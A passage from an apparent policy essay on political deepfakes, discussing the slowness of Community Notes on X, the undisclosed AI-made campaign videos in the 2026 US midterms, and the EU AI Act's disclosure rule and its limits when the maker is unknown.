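X relies largely on user-written Community Notes, which take time to appear because people with differing views must first rate them helpful. Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, concluded that the notes may come too late to slow a misleading post in its early, most viral stage. They studied misleading posts in general. Notes on fake recordings may well take longer, because users can check a false statistic against a published source but have no such source for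 a private conversation that never happened.

Disclosure by the maker would avoid this delay. In the American midterm elections of 2026, campaigns used AI to make harmless substitutes for stock footage, but also to make deepfakes, including one that showed James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, delivering a fabricated monologue. Fortune reported in October that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had by 11 October found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and that more than 70 percent of them did not disclose it. The count includes trivial uses as well as deceptive ones, so it doesn't show how many viewers saw a candidate say invented words without any notice.

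The European Union's AI Act requires anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake to disclose that they did so. Under the version adopted in 2024, this requirement was to start on 2 August 2026. Obviously satirical or artistic works need only a notice that doesn't spoil them. Breaking the rule can bring a fine of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3 percent of its worldwide turnover if that is higher.

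A law like this suits a campaign that puts its name on its advertisements. It would have done little in Slovakia, because the police never found out who made the clip and the duty falls on the maker, not on a politician who forwards the file. New Hampshire already had a law requiring recorded political messages to say who was behind them. Kramer ignored it, and for five weeks nobody knew whom to charge.
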